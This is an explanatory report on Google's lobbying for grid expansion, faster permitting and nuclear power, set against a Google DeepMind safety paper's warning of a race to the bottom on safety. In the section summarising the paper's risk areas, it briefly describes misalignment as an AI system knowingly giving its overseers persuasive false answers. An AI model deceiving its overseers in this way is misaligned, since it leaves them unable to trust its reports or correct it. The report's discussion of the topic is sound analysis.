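# Google's energy and data-center lobbying, the US–China AI race, and the risk from competitive pressure

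## Why does Google lobby about electricity, and what has its AI lab said about competition?

Google's search engine, cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI) products run in data centers, large buildings full of computers that need electricity day and night. Since 2025 the company has pressed the US federal and state governments for a bigger electricity grid, faster approvals for energy projects and support for nuclear power. Its executives sometimes describe this construction as part of a race with China. Google also owns Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, where Shah, Irpan and colleagues warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) of a potential "race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures". Competitive pressure here means the incentive to spend less time or effort on safety because a rival may get ahead.

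The two positions do not obviously conflict. A company can want more electricity for ordinary commercial reasons, and building a power line does not make anyone careless. But electricity is an input to AI, and talk of beating a rival can change how people behave even when they are discussing power lines. Whether the positions conflict depends largely on why electricity has become scarce and on what the lab's researchers wrote, which is narrower than the quotation suggests.

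### Who speaks for Google

Alphabet is Google's publicly traded parent company, and Google is by far its largest business. Google DeepMind is a research lab inside Google that builds the company's Gemini models. Kent Walker's global affairs team handles dealings with governments. Walker signed the company's main statement on energy policy, *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* (Porat, Kurian and colleagues, 2025), along with Ruth Porat, the president and chief investment officer; Thomas Kurian, who runs the cloud business; and James Manyika, who oversees research. The statement contains 15 policy proposals on power generation, the grid and the training of electricians.

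A separate energy team, led by Amanda Peterson Corio, buys the power. Corio described its work on an investor call in November 2025, and Alphabet published the transcript. Her team negotiates with utilities, regulators and local governments, and since 2010 Google has signed more than 170 agreements to purchase over 22 gigawatts (GW) of clean energy worldwide. A gigawatt is a billion watts. Corio said the team now works "energy first," assessing the power supply at a location before the company commits money to building there.

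The safety paper comes from a third group of 30 authors, which includes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg but none of the four executives. Shah and colleagues present it as Google DeepMind's approach, so it is fair to treat it as the lab's position, though not as a statement by the people who lobby. It appeared in April 2025, a month before the energy paper.

### From an AI model to a power plant

An AI model is a program that developers train by having a computer adjust billions of numbers until the program predicts or performs well on a large body of data. Training the most capable models takes months of computation on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's tensor processing units. Answering users' questions takes more computation on the same kinds of chip. This computing power is usually called "compute".

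A data center holds racks of chips and the equipment to cool them. Power plants supply its electricity through transmission lines, which carry high-voltage power over long distances to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. A shortage of any of these can leave a finished building idle. Before a large customer or a new power plant joins the grid, the utility or grid operator must study whether existing equipment can carry the extra load, a process called interconnection.

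A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 AI chips and draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. Cooling and power distribution add perhaps a tenth at an efficient site. (Corio told investors that Google's data centers use 84% less overhead energy than the industry average.) One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so:

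1,000,000 ÷ (1.8 × 1.1) ≈ 500,000 chips

A gigawatt runs fewer chips if the racks are denser. If a rack of 72 chips drew 200 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run about 330,000 chips, though each would presumably do more work. An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt running around the clock equals the consumption of roughly 800,000 homes. EPRI (2026), a research institute that the electricity industry funds, estimates that US data centers drew 21 to 22 GW in 2024, or 4 to 5% of the country's electricity. Each gigawatt is therefore about a fifth of one percent of US electricity use.

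Developers like to have a data center running within a year or two, but getting power from the grid takes longer, for several unrelated reasons. Corio called access to power capacity the first bottleneck and explained that the problem differs by region. Some regions have plenty of power plants but no spare capacity on the power lines, some have spare line capacity but too few plants, and some lack both.

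New transmission lines take the longest to build. Porat and colleagues write that planning and permitting a large one can take a decade or more. Permitting means getting the government approvals, including environmental review, that a project needs before construction. The builder of an interstate line needs rights of way from landowners and the consent of the utility commission in each state along the route, and the states often disagree about who benefits and so who should pay. Federal law may also require an environmental impact statement. These statements take three years on average, run to more than 1,200 pages and are frequently challenged in court before construction begins.

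Shortages of equipment and labor add further delays. The same executives cite waits of 36 to 48 months for power transformers, a figure from an April 2024 industry analysis. Few companies make transformers, and they hesitate to expand because a new factory takes so long to pay for itself. Electricians are also scarce. Google uses an estimate that the country will need 130,000 more of them by 2030 for data centers and factories, while about 10,000 leave the trade each year and 7,000 enter it.

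American electricity demand barely grew for two decades, and utilities planned accordingly. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told *Fortune* that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). An insurance executive in the same article expects 50 to 60% of data center projects to miss the schedules developers are counting on. Local politics has become another obstacle. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

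Arshad also cites figures from the insurance broker Howden showing that, since 2000, power to data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year and US grid capacity by 2%. Data centers took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, so 19% growth would require roughly another 1% of the grid, or half of what it adds in a typical year. If both rates held, compounding would bring data centers' added demand level with everything the grid adds each year by about 2030, leaving nothing for factories, electric cars or new houses.

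Google lobbies about electricity because it can buy chips and land with its own money, but power lines need government approval. State commissions decide what utilities may build and charge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) writes the rules for interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, other federal agencies carry out environmental reviews, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. A company that wants the grid to grow faster has to persuade these agencies, or persuade Congress and the state legislatures to change what the agencies do. Generating power on site avoids some of the queue. Corio said that Google still prefers the grid because a shared system is more reliable and makes better use of its plants, but that it explores building next to a power plant where transmission capacity is too limited and the rules allow it.

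### How much electricity will AI need?

Google's energy paper relies on two forecasts. Porat and colleagues write that FERC's five-year forecast more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and that the United States would use an additional 128 GW before the end of the decade. They also write that new data centers would account for 15 to 90 GW by 2030.

The first number, 128 GW, is wrongly credited to FERC and wrongly described. The executives' own footnote leads to Grid Strategies, which adds up the projections of utilities and other planning bodies. Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* explain that these bodies file their projections with FERC on a standard form, which is presumably why the agency got the credit. The number measures the expected rise in peak demand, the most power that customers draw at any one moment, and it covers every kind of customer. RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies'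 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises* correctly reports that utilities expected peak demand to rise by 128 GW, to 947 GW, by 2029. None of this makes the growth imaginary, but the number is a sum of utilities' expectations, and utilities earn a regulated return on what they build.

The second number is a very wide range because it combines different kinds of evidence. At the low end, the consultancy E3 reviewed 13 projections and estimated 15 to 30 GW of new data center demand. McKinsey estimated 50 to 60 GW. The high end, 93 GW, is the total for data center projects that had applied to utilities for a connection, not a forecast. Porat and colleagues concede in the footnote that nobody knows how much of this is speculation. A developer can apply in several places for one project, so applications will usually overstate what anyone builds.

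More recent forecasts are higher overall but have not settled the question. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) attributes to data centers about 90 GW of the growth that utilities expect between 2025 and 2030, roughly 55% of a total that has risen to 166 GW. The firm itself doubts these figures. In slides for a 2026 conference of NASEO, the association of state energy officials, it compared the utilities' 90 GW with two estimates of 60 to 65 GW, one based on chip shipments and the other on projects scheduled to open by 2029.

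EPRI's 2026 forecast puts US data centers at 45 to 94 GW in 2030, or 9 to 17% of the country's electricity. These are totals, whereas Google's 15 to 90 GW covers only new demand. Subtracting the 21 to 22 GW that data centers already used in 2024 leaves growth of roughly 23 to 73 GW, which is within Google's range but well below its top. EPRI's range is wide because it is uncertain which projects developers will finish. In EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario assumes that most sites now under construction open by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario assumes that all the sites under construction open, along with three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning, which would put data centers at 13% of US electricity.

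Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives a similar estimate, based on shipments of computer equipment. Its central estimate is that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. Their share today is about 4.5% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The estimates from construction sites and equipment shipments roughly agree, which is some reason to believe both.

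The highest and lowest forecasts deserve less weight. *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Bank of America analysts project data center demand will exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. That shortfall is larger than all the growth in EPRI's high scenario, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. At the low end, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration, the government's statistical agency for energy, expects total electricity use to rise by only 2% in both 2026 and 2027. Grid Strategies' slides show growth of 5.7% a year for the second half of the decade. Both forecasts could be right if growth is concentrated in the last years before 2030, but much of the projected growth has not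 happened yet.

The evidence therefore supports Google's claim that data centers will need much more electricity by 2030, but it gives weaker support to any particular number. The lab's researchers were less worried than the executives that a shortage would slow AI research itself. Shah and colleagues considered whether developers could keep quadrupling the compute behind their largest training runs each year, as they had since 2010. They relied on a 2024 analysis of a hypothetical run in 2030 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. Such a run would need a campus of 1 to 5 GW. The analysts concluded that the power would probably be available, and that developers could also spread a run over several sites. In April 2025, then, the lab did not expect electricity to stop progress at the frontier. This does not strictly contradict the energy paper, since powering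 one enormous training run is easier than powering an industry.

### What the lab's researchers wrote about competition

The subject of the April 2025 paper is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Shah and colleagues have in mind a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030. They ask how a developer can prevent severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity, and they sort the dangers into four areas:

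- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the AI system to do harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker who uses a model to attack a power grid is an example.
- **Misalignment:** the system itself knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by giving its overseers persuasive answers that it knows to be false.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. One of the examples is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.
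- **Structural risks:** Shah and colleagues define this area as "harms arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems". The definition adds a condition, that the harms "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing a single system's alignment or safety controls.

Shah and colleagues call these areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They grouped the risks by the kind of remedy each needs, so one disaster can belong to several areas, and some may belong to none. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks because, in their view, a developer can do little about them alone, since such risks "often require new norms or institutions to shape powerful dynamics in the world". Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a revised version since.

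Shah and colleagues mention a race to the bottom in a short passage on governance in their extended abstract, not in their later definition of structural risk. They say that technical work is only half of the picture, and that developers need broader agreement on standards and best practices to prevent such a race. In the introduction, they add that if one incautious developer races ahead without regard to safety, restraint by the others may accomplish very little. Under the paper's limitations, they note that when one company blocks dangerous uses of its model and a competitor does not, a criminal can switch to the competitor's. They leave governance aside, though they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

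The detailed section on structural risks does not name competition between AI developers among its examples. For individuals, Shah and colleagues list AI companions that crowd out real relationships, a weaker sense of achievement as machines take over work, and uncertainty about what information to trust. For societies, they list a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, misinformation, inequality, surveillance, the freezing of moral values in their present state, and the possibility that AI systems become conscious. Their one global example is that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier. They do name competitive pressure a page earlier, in discussing mistakes, where they give the example that armed forces might deploy an unreliable system despite the risks because of pressure from rivals.

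A race between developers seems to fit the paper's definition of a structural risk. It involves several organizations, and the introduction's point about the incautious developer is that changing one party's behaviour would not prevent the harm. The diagram of the four areas also gives "incentives, culture, etc." as the driver of structural risk. But a race fits less well with a condition in the detailed section, which is that the cause should extend over a long enough period that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract it. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research and leave people very little time to react. A race under those conditions might end before any institution could respond. Classifying a race as a structural risk is a reasonable inference from the paper, but the lab has not stated it.

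The idea's origin makes the inference look stronger. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the idea to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed a research center on AI governance at Oxford. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2025 paper with 29 others. Its section on structural risks cites the 2019 article.

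Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's error or a criminal's attack. They wanted analysts to look further back, at how AI systems "both shape and be shaped by the (often competitive) environments" around them. They used the First World War as an example. On one disputed account, Europe's railway timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains worked perfectly and nobody misused them. In many such situations, they argued, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much as it was, and the 2025 definition uses recognizably the same test.

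Their best example concerns competition. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better software would have helped, but the company's position in the market also contributed to the accident.

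Zwetsloot and Dafoe separated the question of how AI changes the conditions in which people compete from the question of how existing competition changes the way people build and use AI. Uber's brake is an example of the second, as would be a lab shortening its safety tests because a rival is about to release a model. Almost all the examples in the 2025 section concern the first. They describe what AI may do to relationships, politics or military balances, with little about how rivalry affects developers. This omission is odd for a lab in Google's position, though perhaps it is only a matter of emphasis, since the section is barely a page long and covers a subject the paper had already set aside.

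In an earlier comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote that to him the word "structural" conveys that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". That is a natural reading, but it does not fully fit the Uber case, in which specific engineers switched off a brake. Market pressure explains their decision but does not make it a good one. Similarly, a company can contribute to a race that it could not stop on its own.

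Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that such pressures have remedies, but that these are much harder to find between countries than within one. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can hold every competitor to the same rules, so that no firm loses by being careful, but no comparable authority has power over governments. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue weapons that choose their own targets only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. American regulators could in principle set a common safety standard for Google and OpenAI, but they could not impose it on a Chinese lab.

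## What has Google asked for on the grid, transmission and permitting?

Since March 2025, Google has published three documents asking American governments to use their authority to expand the electricity grid. The earliest is its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted when the Trump administration invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Energy takes up two paragraphs of its 12 pages. Google called a potential lack of new energy supply the "core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term, and cited a forecast that AI data centers worldwide would need nearly 40 GW more power in 2026 than in 2024. It asked for transmission and permitting reform, better planning, closer links between regional grids, incentives for utilities to use existing equipment more efficiently, and more training in the building trades. It also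 asked for federal and state help with the financial risk of new kinds of power plant and grid equipment. The energy paragraphs don't mention a specific bill or set a deadline.

Google gave more detail a few weeks later in the energy paper by Porat and colleagues. The paper is dated May 2025, though The Washington Times (2025) reported its release on April 30. Of its 15 proposals, eight concern power generation, including three on nuclear power and one on tax credits; six concern the grid, and one concerns electricians. The third document, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), appeared in June 2026 and has one page on energy.

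In March 2025, Google saw a lack of supply as the main obstacle. Two months later, Porat and colleagues wrote that the grid was often as much of a barrier as supply. By January 2026, according to Reuters' *Google says US transmission system is biggest challenge for connecting data centers* (2026), a Google energy executive called connecting to the transmission system the company's biggest problem in powering data centers from the grid.

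### How long does a connection take?

The executive was Marsden Hanna, Google's head of energy and sustainability policy. In October 2026 he told a Politico podcast that utilities quote the company waits of "five years, sometimes ten years" for grid service (Colman 2026, *Google's biggest AI problem is the power grid*). He had given a House subcommittee the same range in February, according to New Kerala's *US AI Ambitions Stalled by Grid Delays*. Techzine's *Connecting data centers to the power grid poses a major obstacle* quotes him as saying in January that one utility expected to need 12 years just to study a connection, which he called "sort of wild".

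Hanna was repeating what utilities had told Google, and he gave no average. But the range is plausible for a site that needs new high-voltage equipment. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center estimate that a large data center takes 18 to 24 months to build and that high-voltage upgrades take 7 to 10 years. A Stanford University study estimates 8 to 12 years for new high-voltage lines. The range is less plausible for the whole country, since some places have spare capacity. The real wait may also be shorter than the quoted one, because some applications ahead in the queue are duplicates that developers will drop.

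Faster permits will help a site that is waiting for a new line, but if it is waiting behind projects that nobody will build, the utility needs a better way of clearing the queue. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviews several ways to do this, such as requiring developers who want to keep their place to commit money or show that their project is reasonably mature. Google's six grid proposals do not include such a rule for data centers.

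The delays also harm the environment, because developers who cannot wait for the grid are planning their own gas plants. BloombergNEF estimates that building and running every gas plant announced for a US data center site would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Someone who doesn't care how fast AI develops could support Google's grid requests for that reason alone.

### New transmission lines

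The states along an interstate line usually argue hardest about money. Suppose a $3 billion line would carry wind power from one state, across a second, to a city in a third. The city gets cheaper electricity. The windy state gets construction jobs and tax revenue, but its power may become more expensive once generators can sell to the city. If regulators split the bill equally, the middle state pays $1 billion and gets little besides pylons, so it has good reason to refuse. If regulators charge the city for everything, its representatives will point out that the line makes the whole grid more reliable. Each state commission answers to its own residents, and one refusal can stop the project.

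Porat and colleagues ask Congress to adopt the transmission provisions of the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024, a bipartisan Senate bill that lapsed without a floor vote. They say the bill would have standardized how regulators divide the cost of a line, so that developers would not have to negotiate the method for each project. It would also have given large lines in the national interest a quicker route to approval, because FERC could have approved a line after a state refused it or took more than a year to decide. Interstate gas pipelines have had a federal route to approval since the 1940s, which is one reason they are easier to site than power lines.

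S&P Global's *US energy subcommittee hears mixed views on FERC grid permitting authority* (2026) describes a House hearing in May 2026 at which former regulators, utility executives and grid experts disagreed about giving the federal government more power over siting. But the witnesses generally supported new federal guidelines on planning lines between regions and dividing their cost. A rule about who pays might therefore be easier to pass than a federal override, and in the three-state example it would remove much of the middle state's reason to object.

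Porat and colleagues argue that utilities still plan mainly for local reliability and give too little thought to future growth. A planner who looks only five years ahead will never start a line that takes ten years to build, and will approve a series of small local repairs instead. FERC's Order 1920, which the agency revised and finalized in 2024, requires grid planners to look 20 years ahead, test several scenarios against seven specified factors and update the plan every five years, but it does not require anyone to build what the plan recommends.

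This rule already existed. Google asked Congress to make it durable by writing additional guidance into law, since a later commission can withdraw an order and a court can strike one down. The risk in court is real. Clark (2026), in *Testimony of The Honorable Tony Clark*, told the May hearing on behalf of state utility regulators that states generally see the value of scenario planning, but that some are litigating how far FERC's authority over it extends.

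### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, has since 1970 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they do before they do it, including when they approve a private project. The law governs procedure. An agency may approve a damaging project so long as it has studied the damage properly, and opponents who think it has not can sue. There are three levels of review:

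- **Environmental impact statement:** a full study of a project likely to have significant effects, with a public comment period on the draft.
- **Environmental assessment:** a shorter study, which an agency uses to establish that the effects will not be significant.
- **Categorical exclusion:** a finding in advance that a whole class of actions normally has no significant effect, so that a project in the class needs neither study.

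The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports a median of 2.2 years for statements that agencies finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019 and somewhat better than the three-year average that Google's executives cite. The council, a White House office, prefers the median because a few reviews that last more than a decade pull up the average. It published these figures in the last week of the Biden administration, which had an interest in showing that its reforms worked, and it counts time only from an agency's formal notice. *How Lawmakers, Google, and a Former Regulator Think the Grid Will Change* (2025), an article that Rep. Scott Peters' office reposted in December 2025, gives an out-of-date average of four and a half years. That matches the council's figure for 2010 to 2018, counting the time up to the agency's final decision,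 but the equivalent figure for 2021 to 2024 was 3.8 years.

*NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023), which Google cites, examined 355 projects that completed an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued before construction in 28% of cases. The rate was 31% for transmission lines and nearly two thirds for solar farms. Privately financed energy projects attracted more lawsuits than public transport projects, yet had shorter permitting times and higher completion rates. At the February 2026 hearing, Rich McCormick, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, said that agencies win about three quarters of the lawsuits, but that litigation can add as much as six years.

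Google asks Congress to expand categorical exclusions for advanced nuclear, geothermal and carbon capture projects, and to reform how courts review environmental decisions. It wants deadlines for federal geothermal leases and drilling permits. It also wants a federal agency to have authority over carbon dioxide pipeline routes, which are now subject to rules that vary by state, much as power lines are.

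A hypothetical geothermal plant on federal land shows how much time a categorical exclusion could save. In this example, drilling and construction take 36 months after the environmental review ends. A full environmental impact statement takes 26 months, the 2024 median, and an environmental assessment takes about 10, the recent average for transport projects. The paperwork for an exclusion is assumed to take two months. The plant also needs a grid connection. Belfer Center researchers report that new plants can spend four to five years in the queue, so the example allows 54 months, starting on the same day as the review.

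| Type of review | Review (months) | Plant finished (month) | Plant delivers power (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | 26 | 62 | 62 |
| Environmental assessment | 10 | 46 | 54 |
| Categorical exclusion | 2 | 38 | 54 |

The exclusion finishes the plant two years earlier than a full statement would, but the power arrives only eight months earlier, because the completed plant then has to wait for the grid. Compared with an assessment, the exclusion saves no time at all. If the queue shrank to two years, the full two-year saving would return. Actual savings could be larger, since a geothermal project may need several reviews in succession and each is a chance for opponents to sue. (They can also challenge an agency's decision to use an exclusion.)

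The example is also relevant to a dispute about how much NEPA matters. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group skeptical of permitting reform, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The council reports that about 99% of federal reviews already take one of the two shorter routes. But that figure includes every minor action, and Google is concerned with the few large projects that do need a full statement, for which two years is a long time. Both sides can be right, because shortening the review helps only until another step becomes the slowest. Google's executives sensibly ask for changes to several steps at once, so NEPA reform alone would probably disappoint them.

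### More power from the existing grid

Some of Google's proposals, such as grid-enhancing technologies, need no new lines. These are devices and software that let existing lines carry more power. One kind uses sensors to measure wind and temperature along a line, because wires can carry more current without overheating on a cool, windy day. Another redirects power from crowded lines to emptier ones. Porat and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy estimate that such tools could free as much as 100 GW of transmission capacity. Hanna has also promoted high-performance conductors, better wires that can replace the old ones, and called them a "no-brainer" at an event in December 2025. The Stanford University study found that much of the grid in the West is underused, and that using this capacity is the fastest way to bring new data centers online.

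Google says utilities do not install these tools everywhere, even if they are cheap and quick, because of the way states regulate utilities' profits. A regulated utility recovers its operating costs from customers without a markup and earns a fixed return on the capital it invests. When that return is higher than its investors require, the utility profits more from an expensive solution than from a cheap one.

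Suppose a crowded corridor needs either a $500 million line or $25 million of sensors and controls. The state allows the utility a 10% return, but investors would accept 8%, so the utility earns a surplus of 2% of its investment each year. That is $10 million for the line and $500,000 for the sensors. Now suppose the sensors would save customers $40 million a year by letting cheap power through the corridor. If the state lets the utility keep a quarter of this saving, its surplus from the sensors rises to $10.5 million a year, slightly more than from the line. Customers keep the other $30 million and do not have to pay for the line.

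This is the "shared-savings" rule that Porat and colleagues propose. They also want state legislatures and Congress to require utilities to consider grid-enhancing technologies in their plans, as Colorado, California and Virginia have begun to do. The two proposals work better together. A utility that must consider sensors but loses money on them can usually find a reason to reject them. A savings rule depends on an honest estimate of the savings, but the utility has the best data and a motive to exaggerate. Alphabet also has a commercial interest here, because its company Tapestry develops AI tools for grid planners and works with PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

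For the western states, the executives propose shared power markets more than equipment. The West has 38 balancing authorities, each of which keeps supply and demand equal in its own territory from moment to moment. An authority that plans alone must hold its own reserve plants for emergencies and may run an expensive plant while a neighbor has cheap power to spare. A shared market lets it buy the neighbor's power and rely on the neighbor's reserves. Google asks state legislatures to let their utilities join such a market, and asks FERC to keep approving them. The two FERC approvals that Porat and colleagues cite as steps toward a market for the whole region are for rival markets with different operators, one in California and one based in Arkansas. The West may therefore end up with two markets and a new boundary between them.

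To shorten waits for transformers, Google asks Congress to renew the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government invest in industries it considers essential to national defense, and to appropriate money for new transformer factories. This is one of the few grid requests that would require direct federal spending. The shortage persisted in the fall of 2026. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that shortages of equipment and skilled labor were threatening even high-profile projects backed by large technology companies.

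Flexible demand could work faster than any of this. Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, so much of its capacity goes unused the rest of the time. For example, a local network might be able to deliver 1,000 megawatts, while its customers use 950 on a few very hot afternoons and never more than 800 otherwise. A data center that always needs 200 megawatts cannot connect without an upgrade. But if it agrees to cut its use by 150 megawatts during those few afternoons, it can connect immediately. If the cuts total 50 hours a year, the data center gives up less than 0.5% of its annual electricity. It can postpone non-urgent work, move it to another site or run on batteries.

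Google has developed software that shifts the power consumption of its data centers in this way. Porat and colleagues ask FERC to work with grid operators, utilities and data centers on incentives for voluntary flexibility of this kind, and ask Congress to give the agency clear instructions. The obstacle now seems to be a lack of common rules more than unwillingness. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) found that data center companies and utilities both wanted faster connections but were still looking for shared operating guidelines. Google has also started to pay for flexibility elsewhere on the grid. *What Google's virtual power plant in PJM says about the race* (Trabish, 2026) describes its contract in PJM's territory involving Voltus, a company that coordinates many small customers so that their batteries and reduced consumption can substitute for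 a power plant.

### Who benefits?

Most of these requests would help anyone who uses electricity. Factories and new housing developments also need transformers, and households in regions with a congested grid pay for that congestion whether or not there is a data center nearby. Consumer advocates could propose shared western markets, longer planning horizons and savings rules without mentioning AI. The rules on flexible demand come closest to a request for Google's own industry, since they are meant to let data centers connect sooner and earn money for reducing their load. They would also spare other customers from paying for some upgrades.

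But a policy open to everyone can still mostly serve the customers whose demand is growing fastest, and utilities expect data centers to account for more than half of the growth in demand through 2030. Whether other customers gain depends on who pays. In the June 2026 paper, Google argues that data centers can lower everyone's rates by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how much new equipment the grid needs. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours lowers this to 8.3 cents if the grid needs no new equipment. If new equipment costs $200 million a year, the saving disappears, and any cost above that raises everyone's rates unless the data center pays the difference.

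Hanna testified at the February hearing that Google pays for all the electricity its data centers use and writes its contracts to cover the additional infrastructure they need, according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026). *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), an article about Google's agreement with the utility AES Indiana, distinguishes between local projects and regional upgrades. A local project, such as a substation at the data center's gate, is fairly easy to trace to one data center, but a regional upgrade serves many customers in several jurisdictions, and regulators have to estimate each one's share. Google's promise to pay is therefore hardest to check for the large regional lines it most wants.

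### A highway program for the grid

The June 2026 paper presents these requests as a national project, an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the electric grid. The name refers to the interstate highways, which President Eisenhower began in 1956. The federal government paid about 90% of their cost, mostly from fuel taxes. Google proposes a "public-private initiative" but does not say what it would cost or how much the public would contribute. It asks Congress for legislation that would speed up construction while protecting the environment, remove obstacles to critical transmission lines, and give power plant developers certainty about their permits.

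The request for permit certainty is new since 2025. At the December 2025 event, Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said investors now fear that the government will revoke permits it has already granted, a problem solar developers have had under the Trump administration. A faster permit is worth less if the next administration can cancel it. By October, though, Google had declined to endorse the main Senate permitting bill.

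The paper also says that a responsible company should add energy capacity for each new data center, pay for the energy and infrastructure it uses, and support the local community. As evidence of its own record, Google says it has contracted for nearly 35 GW of power worldwide, enough for over 28 million American homes. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per home, a household's average consumption, so the comparison assumes that every plant runs at full output all year. Wind and solar farms typically produce only a quarter to two fifths of that.

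Google covers energy in the part of the paper on "widely-deployed AI", which it defines as AI below the frontier. In a separate chapter on the most capable models, Google proposes an industry-funded regulator, under federal oversight, that would verify a developer's safety and security practices before the developer releases a frontier model. It cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability rules for the power grid, as one precedent. The chapter does not discuss electricity or data centers.

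There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Most people who depend on a data center use it for ordinary things, and Google mentions online banking, hospitals and emergency calls. But the same buildings can train frontier models, and Google's March 2025 submission justified its energy requests by the growing needs of both training and everyday use. The regulator would initially cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until it had a better test. A gigawatt can run about 500,000 chips. If each performs a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) useful operations a second, which is realistic for recent hardware, the time to reach the threshold is:

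10²⁶ ÷ (500,000 × 10¹⁵) = 200,000 seconds, or a little over two days

Coordinating that many chips on one training run is difficult, so the real time would be longer. Even at a tenth of that speed, a one-gigawatt site could train a model above the threshold in less than a month and be used to answer users' questions for the rest of the year. The division between frontier and widely deployed AI makes sense for models but not for data centers, because the same site can do both kinds of work.

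In the three documents, none of Google's grid, transmission or permitting requests comes with a condition about AI safety or security. The conditions Google accepts concern electricity bills, new generating capacity and local communities. Its March 2025 submission suggests joint research with the government on the security of data centers and chips, but as a separate proposal. The energy section of that submission follows a complaint that AI policymaking had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". By June 2026 Google was proposing a regulator and annual audits for frontier developers, a considerable change, but it did not connect them to its requests for power.

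Congress could tie help with infrastructure to the audits Google proposes, for instance by reserving the fastest grid connections for companies that pass them. Such a rule would suit data centers much better than transmission lines, because a data center has one operator, while a transmission line serves a whole region and usually belongs to a utility rather than an AI company.

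## What has Google asked for on nuclear power, and when would it deliver?

Three of the 15 proposals in Google's 2025 energy paper concern nuclear power, even though a data center takes about two years to build and a reactor takes much longer. Google's explanation starts with its goal of running on carbon-free electricity at every hour of the day. That is harder than buying as much clean power over a year as the company uses, because surplus solar power at noon does not run a data center at midnight.

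Caroline Golin, then Google's global head of energy market development, spoke about the company's power needs and an AI race with China at a nuclear industry conference in early 2025. According to Newsio's *Google says U.S. is facing a power capacity crisis in AI race*, she said Google had run into the "very stark reality" that the grid lacked the capacity to power its data centers in the short term, and perhaps in the long term. Google had also concluded that the growth of renewables might be making the grid less stable, and that utilities were investing in gas plants as a backup. It therefore wanted clean sources of firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour.

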